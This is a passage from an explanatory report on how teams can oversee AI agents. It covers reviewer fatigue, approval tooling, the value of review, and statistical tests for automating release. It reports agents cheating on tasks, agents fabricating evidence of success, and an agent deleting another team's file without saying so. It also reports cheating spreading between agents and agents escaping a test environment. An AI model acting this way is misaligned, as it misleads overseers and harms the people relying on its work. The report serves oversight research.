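Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents damages the abilities that supervision requires. A good overseer has to pay attention, know what the agent is doing, and be skilled enough at the task to recognise a mistake. An agent that rarely needs help gives the overseer little reason to stay alert and takes over the work that would have kept them in practice. When something goes wrong, the overseer is then poorly prepared to notice it or take over.

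The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument about automation in 1983. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris later described an "out-of-the-loop performance problem", in which operators who watch a system instead of running it lose track of what is happening. Mitchell and colleagues add that if developers train AI models on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the models may learn to write confident summaries that further discourage scrutiny.

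The evidence for these claims is uneven. Anthropic's trial supports the idea that attention drops within a session. The loss of skill would take months or years, and the evidence for it comes from studies of other kinds of work, such as one of endoscopists who had used AI during colonoscopies. Mitchell and colleagues cite no long-term study of the catch rate of people supervising agents, and they present the feedback loop as a risk without showing that it has happened. An organisation could test whether its own staff lose skill by continuing to plant errors for a year.

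Fatigue also explains little of the low catch rate in the trial. Even early in a session, testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands, so keeping them that fresh throughout would have raised the overall catch rate only from 13.6% to about 17%. Something besides tiredness contributed to the misses, possibly a habit of clicking through prompts that testers had before the trial.

Reviewers may miss harmful actions partly because of the prompts they see. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let actions through automatically. In 31, the prompt hadn't given users enough information, because it showed the command but not its effect on their files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain anything, so even a fully rested expert couldn't judge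 it from the prompt.

This matters for the choice of remedy, because breaks can help a tired reviewer but not one who can't see what a command will do. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular practice without AI. EU rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray inspection at a stretch, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, a thesis, notes that researchers know little about how performance changes over that time.

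Warning people about the risks may not help much either. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users could both hear about more problems and approve more freely. Developers who inspected diffs, which show what has changed, were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without close review. This fits the idea that people check more closely when they have something concrete to check.

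### Right answers from wrong methods

Some errors don't show in the result at all. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, describe fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on ordinary research tasks. (Passi also worked on the Microsoft interviews and the paper with Mitchell, so the three are not independent.)

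In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method was to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent's answer passed because it fell within the accepted range. But when the researchers read through its work, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that fly happened to move at close to the average speed.

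Another task involved labelling the moments when a fly's leg was on the ground. The programming language Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs without errors, and the graph looks plausible.

These are a few cases from one laboratory, and the researchers were looking for faults, so they don't show how common such errors are. But they do affect which errors a team should plant. If all the planted errors produce visibly wrong results, the catch rate won't measure how often reviewers catch work that reaches an acceptable result by a flawed method and may fail on the next dataset.

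Reading the complete record is rarely practical. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The lead researcher in the laboratory had a quicker way to check the leg data. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so he plotted both and looked for opposite waves. If they were missing, something had already gone wrong. However, the plot wouldn't reveal a one-frame shift, and he needed to know how flies walk to think of this check.

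Passi and Singh conclude that people can intervene effectively only if they know what the system can do, can see what it is doing, and have real control over it. In the products they observed, more effort went into pause buttons and approval prompts than into helping people understand the work.

### What better tools can restore

Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the objection that this is a tooling problem, which clearer records and explanations would solve. But they argue that people seldom read explanations closely, that explanations can be wrong, and that no interface can fix an exhausting shift.

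Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested one such tool in *From Review to Reuse*. It turns the record of a finished task into a diagram of connected steps, and the user can open each step to see its inputs and outputs. Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed completed office tasks, sometimes with only the chat, progress list and output, and sometimes with the diagram as well. Their judgments of whether the task had succeeded were correct in 7 of 23 sessions without the diagram and 15 of 23 with it.

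| Error in the work | Correct without diagram | Correct with diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a fictional place in a CV as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Sent two groups of articles to the wrong destinations | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Left out a separate sheet for non-fiction books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Added old customer reviews along with the new ones | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

The numbers for each task are very small, but the pattern makes sense. The diagram helped most when the mistake changed the diagram's shape, for example when a branch was missing. It helped little with the fictional place, which people could catch only by questioning the content of the CV.

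People also understood the work better with the diagram. They recalled 94% of the agent's main steps, up from 78%, and answered 82% of questions about the process correctly, up from 57%. The diagram made no significant difference on a related task afterward. People succeeded in 17 of 23 sessions when they adapted the diagram and 13 of 23 when they wrote a new prompt. Time taken and reported difficulty did not differ significantly either.

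How people used the evidence also seems to have mattered. Those who looked only at the output were right in 1 of 10 sessions, while those who compared sources, such as the prompt against the output, were right in 17 of 23. Those who compared sources without the diagram were still right in 6 of 10. The people who compared sources may have been more careful in general, but any team can ask its reviewers to do the same without buying a tool.

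The study has two large gaps. First, every task under review contained an error, so someone who always answered "failed" would have scored 100%. Without correct tasks, there is no way to tell whether the diagram made people better at spotting faults or merely more suspicious. Second, participants reviewed only two or three tasks each, after a practice one. That is a fair test of whether better information helps a fresh reviewer, but it can't show whether the diagram would keep a reviewer attentive through the fiftieth review of the day. Mitchell and colleagues think tools can't solve that part of the problem.

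### Checking that a refusal takes effect

Software can carry on even after a reviewer catches an error and clicks Reject. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, using public workflows for n8n, a platform for connecting applications into automated processes. They ran the final part of each workflow twice with identical content, once choosing Approve and once choosing Reject, and intercepted the outgoing requests so that none reached a real service.

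The researchers began with 100 workflows and could make a fair comparison in 59. In four of those 59, the protected action ran even after the person pressed Reject. Three of the four never checked which button the person had pressed. One of these sent a reply to a customer, one queued a video for production, and one published a social media post. The fourth followed its rejection path correctly, then recorded the item's status as "Approved". An auditor who checked only that each workflow had an approval step would have passed all four.

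Four in 59 is 6.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7% to 16.2%. Deng and colleagues caution that their tests don't estimate how common the fault is in live systems. They picked workflows whose approval paths they could interpret, and companies may test their own workflows more thoroughly than people test free templates.

These failures came from the software around the AI models rather than the models themselves. In a separate test, three models went through 300 rejections without carrying out the forbidden action. The software was less dependable, particularly when people changed their minds. In Agno, a framework for building agents, a user approved a bank transfer and then withdrew it in favour of another. The original transfer still went through in all four runs with each model.

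Approvals can get lost too. CrewAI, another framework, failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved actions after certain kinds of pause. Each time a team changes the workflow, it should therefore test approval and refusal at every approval step, as well as withdrawal after approval. It should check the result in the system the action would have changed, because a refused action may still have happened even if the approval log recorded the refusal correctly.

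## Choosing which plans, actions and outputs a person should see

A team that knows its reviewers' catch rate can estimate whether a given item is worth showing to them. If nobody reviews the item, the team expects to lose p·L, where p is the chance that the item is bad and L is the loss that stopping it would avert. A reviewer with catch rate d reduces that expected loss by p·d·L. But the reviewer may also stop a good item. This happens with probability (1 − p)·f, where f is the false-stop rate, and costs D in delay and rework. The reviewer's time costs c either way. The value of reviewing one item is therefore:

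V = p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·D − c

Suppose, using invented figures, that 10% of pull requests are bad, reviewers catch 70% of those, and each bad one that gets through costs $2,000. Reviewers also stop 5% of the good ones, at a cost of $100 each, and a review takes 20 minutes at $1.50 a minute. On average, a review prevents $140 of losses and costs $4.50 in false stops and $30 in time, for a net gain of $105.50. If the other figures stay the same, review loses money once fewer than about 2.5% of pull requests are bad.

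L includes only the harm that a reviewer's rejection can still prevent. If an agent emailed a customer halfway through its task, rejecting the finished work won't recall the email.

### Ranking items when reviewers' hours are fixed

Most teams have a set number of reviewer hours. They pay for those hours whichever items they review, so c no longer helps them choose between items. They should instead rank items by value before time cost, per minute of review:

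(p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·D) / minutes of review

The team works down this list until the reviewers' hours run out. A ten-minute check that yields $100 ranks above an hour-long audit that yields $300, because six such checks fit into the same hour and yield $600. If the last item the team reviews still yields $5 a minute and a reviewer costs $1.50 a minute, hiring another reviewer would pay.

The catch rate, d, depends on how many other items the reviewer has to read. The reviewer catches d times the number of bad items in the queue, so a longer queue lowers the total caught if d falls by a larger proportion than the number of bad items rises. If all the items are equally risky and the first minute on each is the most productive, spreading the time thinly catches more. But the total can fall if reviewers need several minutes to understand an item, or if the extra items are safer than the original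 ones and tire the reviewer.

Adding routine prompts to a review queue can reduce the number of bad prompts a reviewer catches. Suppose software picks out the 20 riskiest permission prompts in a session, and four of them are bad. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, and at that rate a reviewer would catch 0.68 of the four on average. If the team adds 180 routine prompts, one of them bad, and shuffles them all together, three quarters of the prompts come after the fiftieth, where the testers caught about 5%. Even if the reviewer still catches 17% in the first 50, the average rate falls to 8%. The reviewer then catches 0.40 of the five bad prompts on average, 41% fewer than before, while answering ten times as many prompts. The real drop may be smaller or larger, and a team can measure its own by planting errors at different points in the day.

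### A day with 1,000 actions

Suppose a team's agents take 1,000 actions in a day and eight of them are irreversible, the same share as in Anthropic's data. All the other inputs here are invented:

- Of the reversible actions, 1% are bad, and stopping a bad one averts a loss of $20.
- Of the irreversible actions, 2% are bad, and stopping a bad one averts a loss of $10,000.
- A 30-second look catches 10% of bad actions and wrongly stops 1% of good ones.
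- A five-minute review catches 60% and wrongly stops 5%.
- A false stop costs $10, and a reviewer costs $1.50 a minute.

| | 30 seconds on all 1,000 | 5 minutes on the 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer time | 8 hours 20 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Bad actions caught, on average | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Loss averted | $180 | $960 |
| Cost of false stops | $99 | $4 |
| Cost of time | $750 | $60 |
| Net value | −$669 | $896 |

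Reviewing everything catches ten times as many bad actions but loses money, because almost all of them would have cost little to fix. If the team has the full 8 hours 20 minutes for review, it can check the eight irreversible actions and still have time for 23 pull requests at 20 minutes each.

The result depends on the invented losses. If the average bad reversible action cost about $1,600 instead of $20, the two approaches would be equally valuable. Losses could be that high if, for example, an agent made customer records public for an afternoon. Reviewing the eight pays only if the average bad one would cost more than about $670.

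The team also has to identify the eight irreversible actions before they run. A rule that flags certain types of action, such as payments, messages to outsiders and deletions without a backup, can catch some of them. On the figures above, each irreversible action the rule misses costs $112 in lost value and each unnecessary flag costs about $8, so it is worth accepting up to 14 unnecessary flags to catch one more irreversible action.

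Evidence about the size of real losses is poor. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. A language model rated 40.7% as describing no real damage, 38.1% a recoverable loss, 17.1% damage that was costly to put right, and 3.4% irreversible or critical harm. Nobody verified the complaints, and people are more likely to post about serious failures than minor ones. Hard-to-reverse damage was about 50 times rarer in the episodes that Tang and colleagues examined than in these complaints, although the definitions differ.

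Rare, severe incidents can account for most of the average loss. If a recoverable loss costs $50, a costly one $1,000 and a severe one $50,000 (again invented), the 3.4% of incidents in the public complaints that were severe account for 90% of the total loss. A team that uses one average L for everything will spend too much time reviewing ordinary items and too little on the few that could cause severe losses.

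### How much the chance of bad work varies

A team can't use another team's value of p if their agents run on different models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports the share of runs in which agents cheated to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the same tests, also lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1%, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%.

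On this measure, replacing Gemini 3.8 Flash with GPT-6.2 Astra would remove as much cheating as a reviewer who caught 98.7% of it. Changing the model may therefore be a better use of money than adding reviewers. But the averages don't show which scenarios led each model to cheat, and they exclude honest mistakes. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case that the tests count as cheating, in which an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

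Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives a better idea of how often code falls short for any reason. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, asked experienced open-source developers to build tasks from the projects they maintain and set the standards for merging a solution. A solution that fails any blocking standard scores zero, and the others receive a weighted score. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Kimi K3 17.7%.

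These scores aren't merge rates, because an acceptable solution can still lose points. But no solution can score more than 100%, so if the overall score is an average across solutions, at least 45.5% of Opus 5.5's solutions passed every blocking standard and at most 54.5% failed one or more. For Kimi K3, at most 82.3% failed. Both maximums are far above the 2.5% at which the invented pull-request review breaks even, although the tasks are deliberately hard.

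Harder work can also widen the gap between models. On FrontierCode 1.1, the model SWE-2 scored 50.0%, close to Opus 5.5's 54.6%. On version 2.0, which has stricter standards and reference solutions that change 89% more lines, it scored 23.9%, barely half of Opus 5.5's score. A team that measured p on small fixes would underestimate it for large ones, and by more for some models than for others.

An average failure rate can mislead even for one model and one kind of work. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran an agent eight times on each of 150 software tasks. It failed in 32% of runs overall, but it solved 77 of the tasks every time and 28 of them never, so the observed failure rate was either zero or 100% for 70% of the tasks. Knowing which tasks the agent reliably solves and which it doesn't would help reviewers a lot. A team can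 start by recording failures separately for each type of work, such as database changes and page layouts.

Agents can pass tests by cheating, so a pass may be weaker evidence of good work than it seems. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited every run. When the prompt didn't forbid cheating, 37.1% of the passes involved it, for example by searching the internet for a published solution. When the prompt listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the overall cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more under such prompts, so a team that adds a warning should measure p again before reducing review.

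Other agents can also change p. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated.

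Once a reviewer finds a bad item, work by agents that saw it should move up the review list. The team should also remove that item from any record that other agents read. Stopping the first cheat early is worth more than the formula shows, because L for that item doesn't count other agents' copies of it.

A team that reviews only its highest-ranked items will learn nothing new about p for the rest, so it still needs some random audits.

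### Reviewing plans, actions or outputs

Reviewing a plan, an action or an output changes every term in the formula, not only the time it takes.

| | Plan | Action | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| What one review covers | The whole task, before the work | One step | The whole task, after the work |
| What the reviewer can easily miss | Mistakes in carrying out a good plan | How the steps fit together | Effects outside the submitted work |
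| What a correct stop saves | The wasted run and its effects | The effects of that step | The harm from releasing the work |
| What a false stop costs | Some replanning | An idle agent or a detour | Rework on a finished task |

Plan review is quick and comes before any damage. How much it catches depends on when agents go wrong and whether anyone could tell at the time.

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,184 failed runs by command-line agents, using seven models, each with three agent programs. A model drafted labels for each run, and two people then checked the full record and determined when the agent made the error that decided the outcome, when it could no longer recover, and when the first outward sign of trouble appeared. The median decisive error came at step 7, the median point at which recovery became impossible at about step 12, and the median first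 visible sign at about step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps.

A reviewer who waits for an error message will therefore usually arrive too late to save the run. Even one who watches every step has little time to intervene. When Zhao and colleagues measured the gap between the decisive error and the point of no return within each run, the median was one step, even though those medians are five steps apart. In 43.9% of runs, the agent had at least three steps in which it could still recover.

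One agent tried to move into a project's folder at step 2, but the command failed without an error message. The agent then built an entire website in the wrong place and discovered the problem only at step 23. A simple automatic check that the agent was in the right folder would have helped, but plan review wouldn't have, because the plan was fine.

Plan review is better suited to catching other errors. In 30.7% of the failed runs, the agent acted on an unverified assumption, and in 14.9% it ignored or forgot a stated requirement. A developer who knows the system can often spot a false assumption if the agent has to write it down. So a plan should list the agent's assumptions about the project and how it checked them, as well as what it intends to do. The two categories cover 45.6% of failures, but plan review would probably catch fewer than that, because agents also make these errors after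 the plan is complete.

The reviewer also needs to know what the user asked for. Zhao and colleagues had a model read the beginnings of runs and predict which were already headed for failure. It identified 18.2% of them when given only the task's name and 28.8% when also given the requirements. Very few of its warnings came while the run could still be saved. A person might do better but would have just as little evidence.

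The runs used models from 2025 and earlier-generation agent programs, so step 7 is not a deadline for current agents. The labels are also hindsight judgments, which Shen and colleagues give good reason to distrust. They restarted a coding agent from many points in 47 of its failed runs and measured how often it succeeded from each. A sharp fall in the success rate showed where the run actually went wrong.

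They then asked four AI models to read the same runs and pick out the first mistake. Only 7 of 188 answers named the step where the agent's chances fell the most. The chances didn't fall at all at about two-thirds of the chosen steps that the researchers tested. The human annotator did little better, as the chances didn't fall at 5 of the 10 steps tested. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chances fell gradually over several steps, so there wasn't one clear mistake to find.

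Despite this, the general timing is similar in the two studies. In Shen and colleagues' runs, the median decisive step came 28% of the way through, and in 35 of the 47 runs the decisive step came no later than the agent's first edit. Most decisive steps were ordinary reads, after which the agent settled on a wrong diagnosis. This supports reviewing the plan after the agent has explored the project and before it edits anything, as in Claude Code's plan mode. The reviewer should question the diagnosis first, because even a neat list of edits will fail if the diagnosis is wrong.

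The results from Shen and colleagues don't support stopping agents early as a general rule. Restarting every run at step 10 lowered the expected success rate by an estimated 7 percentage points, because it also discarded runs that were going well. Restarting only where measurements showed it would help raised the rate from 44% to 57%. But those measurements took hundreds of repeat runs for each failure, which no reviewer could do while an agent waits.

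Agents also correct many of their own mistakes. In Zhao and colleagues' data, 71% of successful runs recovered from at least one error. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts. A reviewer might therefore leave an agent alone when it first hits an error and check on it if it is still trying to fix the same error ten steps later.

Better-targeted interventions can improve results. In *Learning When and How to Intervene*, Jiangrui Zhao, Chenglong Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to check each action before it ran. On 50 software tasks, it intervened 242 times. The researchers judged that 109 interventions helped, 106 made no difference and 27 did harm, and the number of tasks solved rose from 15 to 22. The interventions came from a model rather than a person, and only on software tasks, but the harmful ones show that D includes more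 than lost time, because a mistaken correction can send a good run off course.

Well-timed review earlier in a run doesn't remove the need to review the output. In 26% of the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the agent claimed success with fabricated evidence, usually once it could no longer recover. A reviewer with five minutes may do better to run one independent test than to read the agent's explanation of why its own tests passed.

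### Making mistakes cheaper

Sometimes the best response to a risky item is to reduce the loss, L. A safeguard that removes a share r of the loss saves p·r·L on average, while review saves p·d·L, so the safeguard averts more whenever r is greater than d. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, so a backup that recovers a fifth of the loss would avert more loss than a reviewer with that catch rate. The backup also wouldn't become less effective as the number of actions grows.

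Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* argues for this approach. Its writer often didn't understand Claude Code's permission prompts and began giving blanket approval to common commands. He prefers the protections that companies already use against human error, including version control (which keeps earlier copies of the code), gradual releases, and access limited to what the job requires. Companies can limit access more strictly for agents than for employees, because they can create a separate copy of an agent for each task and give it only the files for that task.

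A gradual release can make a large difference. Suppose a faulty update would cost $10,000 if it reached every user. If the company releases it to 1% of users first, and notices and withdraws it there, the loss may fall to about $100. With a 5% chance of a fault and a 60% catch rate, a review before release would have averted $300 on average, but now averts only $3, which is less than the cost of two and a half minutes of a reviewer's time. (These figures are invented too.)

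The saving depends on the fault showing up during the trial and on the harm growing with the number of users. A slow data leak or a security hole may go unnoticed during the trial. An update that deletes the central database does the same damage however few people receive it, so someone should still review that kind of change.

Undo also has limits. *Terminal Agents* (2026) describes a run in which a destructive change broke a software library that the command line itself needed. Every later command failed, and the agent would have had to use the broken system to repair it. Backups therefore need to be stored where the agent can't change them, and restoring them has to work without the agent's tools. Someone also has to notice the loss before the backup expires. The agent that deleted another team's 9,100 MB file left no report, and a backup kept for one week wouldn't help if the team first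 looked for the file two weeks after the deletion.

Narrow permissions can prevent irreversible harm, but they also block useful work, as false stops do. An agent without access to the production database can't delete it or fix an urgent fault there. The team can reduce this problem by granting access for one task and having a person review the actions that use it.

One commenter on the Understanding AI essay objected that a sealed environment works only if the agent can't break out of it, and human approval only if the agent can't talk people into approving. InternetUA reports that the first kind of failure happened in July 2026, when a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Narrow permissions still remove a lot of risk for most agents in everyday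 work. For agents with strong hacking skills, a team should estimate r from attempts to break the barrier rather than assume it is 100%.

### What the law requires regardless of the calculation

A review can be part of a legal duty even if the formula gives it a negative value. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The category includes many systems for hiring, judging creditworthiness and running critical infrastructure. It probably covers an agent that ranks job applicants but not one that fixes login pages.

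Under Article 14, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, guard against trusting it too readily, override its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. The article doesn't generally require a person to check every output. But for certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. There are some exceptions, but otherwise this check is required whatever the value of V.

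The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the Act's high-risk rules, so organisations should check the amended text for the date that applies to their kind of system.

Article 14 leaves open who may halt a system and on what evidence. Another part of the Act requires organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but each organisation still has to choose those people and decide how much authority they get. An overseer who needs a manager's approval to press the stop button may be unable to press it in time. Overseers who may press it on a hunch may repeatedly halt useful work, and managers may then take that authority away. An organisation can avoid much of this by writing down, for each agent, who may halt it without approval and what evidence they need. For an agent that pays invoices, one payment to an unknown account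 might be enough.

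## How many expert judgments are needed before work goes out unreviewed

Once a team has ranked its outputs by risk, it will want to release some of them unreviewed, but it first needs evidence that few of those are bad. Suppose its rule is to release any documentation change that passes the automatic tests, and it will accept errors in up to 5% of those changes. If an expert judges a random sample of 59 and finds them all acceptable, the team can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%.

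The figure comes from asking how easily a bad rule could pass. If exactly 5% of outputs were bad, each one would have a 95% chance of being acceptable, and n in a row would all be acceptable with probability 0.95ⁿ. The team wants that probability to be no more than 5%:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

That rounds up to 59. With a higher error rate, a clean sample would be even less likely. "95% confident" therefore means that a rule at or above the limit would pass at most one time in 20.

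Good rules can fail this test too. A rule with a true error rate of 2% would produce 59 clean outputs only 30% of the time. A larger sample with room for an error or two gives it a better chance:

| Errors allowed | Judgments needed for a 5% limit | Chance of passing if the true rate is 2% | Chance of passing if it is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 55% | 87% |

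Stricter limits require more judgments. A 1% limit requires 299 judgments that find no errors. Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3*, a guide for quality engineers, rounds this to 300. Dividing three by the limit gives a good approximation for any small limit. At 20 minutes each, 59 judgments take about 20 hours and 299 take about 100.

The limit should depend on what errors and reviews cost. In the invented pull-request example, review cost more than it saved once fewer than about 2.5% of pull requests were bad. A team with those costs could use 2.5% as its limit, which would require 119 expert judgments with no bad pull requests found.

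### Testing many rules at once

Teams usually have several possible rules and don't know which is best. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, give a method for choosing among them. It works as follows:

1. A generator model proposes an answer, and a verifier model gives it a score from 0 to 1 along with feedback. If the score is too low, the generator tries again, up to a fixed number of rounds.
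2. The team lists its candidate rules. Each combines a score threshold with a round limit, for example "release the first answer that scores at least 0.95 within four rounds, and otherwise send the task to an expert".
3. For each pilot task, the software picks one of the thresholds at random and runs the workflow until an answer passes or the rounds run out. An expert judges the answer that passed. The pilot ends when the experts have made a set number of judgments.
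4. Each candidate gets an exact binomial test. If the experts found B errors among the R answers it would have released, the test computes the chance of seeing B or fewer errors in R answers when the true rate equals the limit. With R = 59 and B = 0, this is the calculation above.
5. A correction for multiple tests decides which candidates pass.
6. The team uses the approved rule with the highest estimated automation rate, meaning the share of tasks released without human review. If no rule passes, experts handle everything.

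Pilot tasks on which no answer passes use no expert time, but they still count when estimating the automation rate. One expert judgment can also apply to several rules. If an answer first passes in round three, every rule with that threshold and a limit of three or more rounds would have released the same answer, so the judgment counts for all of them. A rule with a different threshold might have released another answer, so it needs its own evidence.

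The correction matters because a bad rule may pass by luck when many are tested. Three thresholds and ten round limits give 30 candidates. If all 30 had error rates right at the limit and the tests were independent, at least one would pass a 5% test 79% of the time. In practice the tests overlap, so the figure would be lower. Cho and Sun use a weighted version of the Holm procedure, which divides the permitted chance of a wrong approval among the candidates and starts with the one that has the strongest evidence. Whenever a candidate passes, its share goes to the others. In their main test, a ten-round rule with no errors needs at most 88 judged answers, compared with 45 at the same 90% confidence if it were the only candidate.

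The team sets δ, the risk it will accept of approving a rule that exceeds the error limit. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule's error rate among released answers is within that limit. This guarantee holds for any number of judgments and requires no knowledge of how the models work, but it's possible that no rule will pass.

### Why some rules take thousands of judgments

Cho and Sun also prove a lower bound on the effort. Let Δ be the quality margin, the gap between the error limit and the rule's true error rate, and let η be the accepted risk of falling short of a target automation rate. Any method that meets both the quality guarantee and the automation target needs a number of judgments that grows at least in proportion to:

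(log(1/δ) + log(1/η)) / Δ²

Halving the margin quadruples the effort. Extra confidence takes much less additional effort. If both risks start at 10%, cutting δ to 1% raises the expression by only half. The proof covers margins up to half the error limit, and the effort required by the paper's own method grows at the same rate, so a better method couldn't avoid the Δ² term.

In simulations, the number of judgments needed rose steeply as the true error rate approached the limit. With a 10% error limit and a target of automating 90% of tasks, the method needed 600 judgments when the true error rate was 5% and 16,300 when it was 9%. The workflows' answers passed the verifier equally often, and the workflows differed only in how many of those answers were wrong.

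Running the AI more times can't make up for missing judgments. The proof uses two workflows in which the generator always gives the same answer and the verifier always gives it a perfect score. The error rate is safely below the limit in one and slightly above it in the other. Their scores and logs are identical, so even a million more runs wouldn't show which one the team has. Only someone who knows whether an answer is right can tell them apart, and that person has to judge enough answers to distinguish two similar error rates. Random variation in a measured rate shrinks with the square root of the sample size, which is where the Δ² comes from.

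More runs do show how often answers pass the verifier, information the team needs to choose between two safe rules with similar automation rates.

### A test on financial questions

Cho and Sun tried the method on 8,495 questions about company financial reports, many of which required combining figures from several tables. The generator was gpt-5.4-mini, the verifier was the stronger gpt-6-luna, and each question could take up to ten rounds. They set the error limit at 5% and δ at 10%. They repeated the calibration 30 times for each number of judgments and tested the chosen rules on 1,000 held-out questions.

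| Expert judgments | Average automation rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.50% |
| 1,500 | 6.45% |
| 2,000 | 11.45% |
| 2,500 | 15.00% |
| 3,000 | 17.50% |
| 4,000 | 21.67% |
| 5,000 | 24.17% |

The error rate among released answers stayed near 1.20% throughout. An individual organisation would mostly have ended up with either no approved rule or one that automates 25% of the held-out questions, although the averages suggest a gradual improvement. With 1,000 judgments, 27 of the 30 runs approved no rule. The other three approved the 25% rule, which releases an answer only if it gets a perfect score within ten rounds. With 5,000 judgments, 29 of the 30 runs approved that rule.

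So even with unlimited judgments, this workflow would have stayed at about 25% unless another candidate had turned out to be safe. The main obstacle was the verifier, which gave high scores to many wrong answers, though 89% of the generator's answers were correct by the tenth round. Rules that released an answer after three or five consecutive scores of at least 0.90 or 0.95 automated 77% to 87% of questions, but 5.7% to 8.2% of the released answers were wrong. A verifier that better separated right answers from wrong ones could have released far more. Thresholds between 0.95 and 1.00, which the study didn't test, might also have helped.

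The figure of 5,000 is also partly a result of testing several thresholds. The two lower thresholds let through most questions, so they used most of the judgments. Based on the held-out automation rates, at most about one judgment in eight concerned the perfect-score rule. A team that had chosen this rule in advance and tested only that could have used the simple test. With a true error rate of 1.2%, the rule would have had about an 81% chance of passing at 95% confidence with 124 judgments.

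On 1,676 harder questions, no rule was approved at the 5% limit in any run, even with 800 judgments. The perfect-score rule had an error rate of only 1.48% in the calibration data, but there was too little evidence to approve it. At a 10% limit, it was approved in 22 of 30 runs with 800 judgments. Further rounds also did harm at a lower threshold of 0.90, where 13% of the answers that passed in the first round were wrong, compared with 25% of those that first passed later.

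Whether 5,000 judgments are worthwhile depends on how many tasks the team handles. If judging an answer takes as long as doing the task, a rule that automates a quarter of the work saves as much time as the judging took after 20,000 tasks. But a team that already reviews everything before release can record those reviews as its pilot with very little extra work, as long as it follows the random assignment of thresholds.

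### Choosing on one set of cases and testing on another

A simpler way to avoid choosing a rule that only passed by luck is to pick it using one set of cases and test it on another. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure developed at the AI data company Scale AI that does this. A team uses the first set to pick the cheapest rule that appears to meet its target, then freezes the rule and tests it on the second set. If the rule fails and the team adjusts it, the next test needs new cases.

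They applied the procedure to 750 medical-record audits, using each agent's stated confidence to decide which audits a clinician should review. Without review, GPT-5.4 got 72.8% right and Sonnet 5 got 72.5%. To reach the 76% accuracy target, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%, evidently because Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to which of its answers to check.

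This target covers the whole system, including the cases people correct, so a system can meet it while releasing a lot of bad work. Suppose an agent releases 70% of cases and gets 70% of those right, while reviewers get 95% of the rest right. The system is right 77.5% of the time, which is above the target, but 30% of the unreviewed work is wrong. A team worried about unreviewed work should set a separate limit for it, as Cho and Sun do.

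### When the sample sizes are too small

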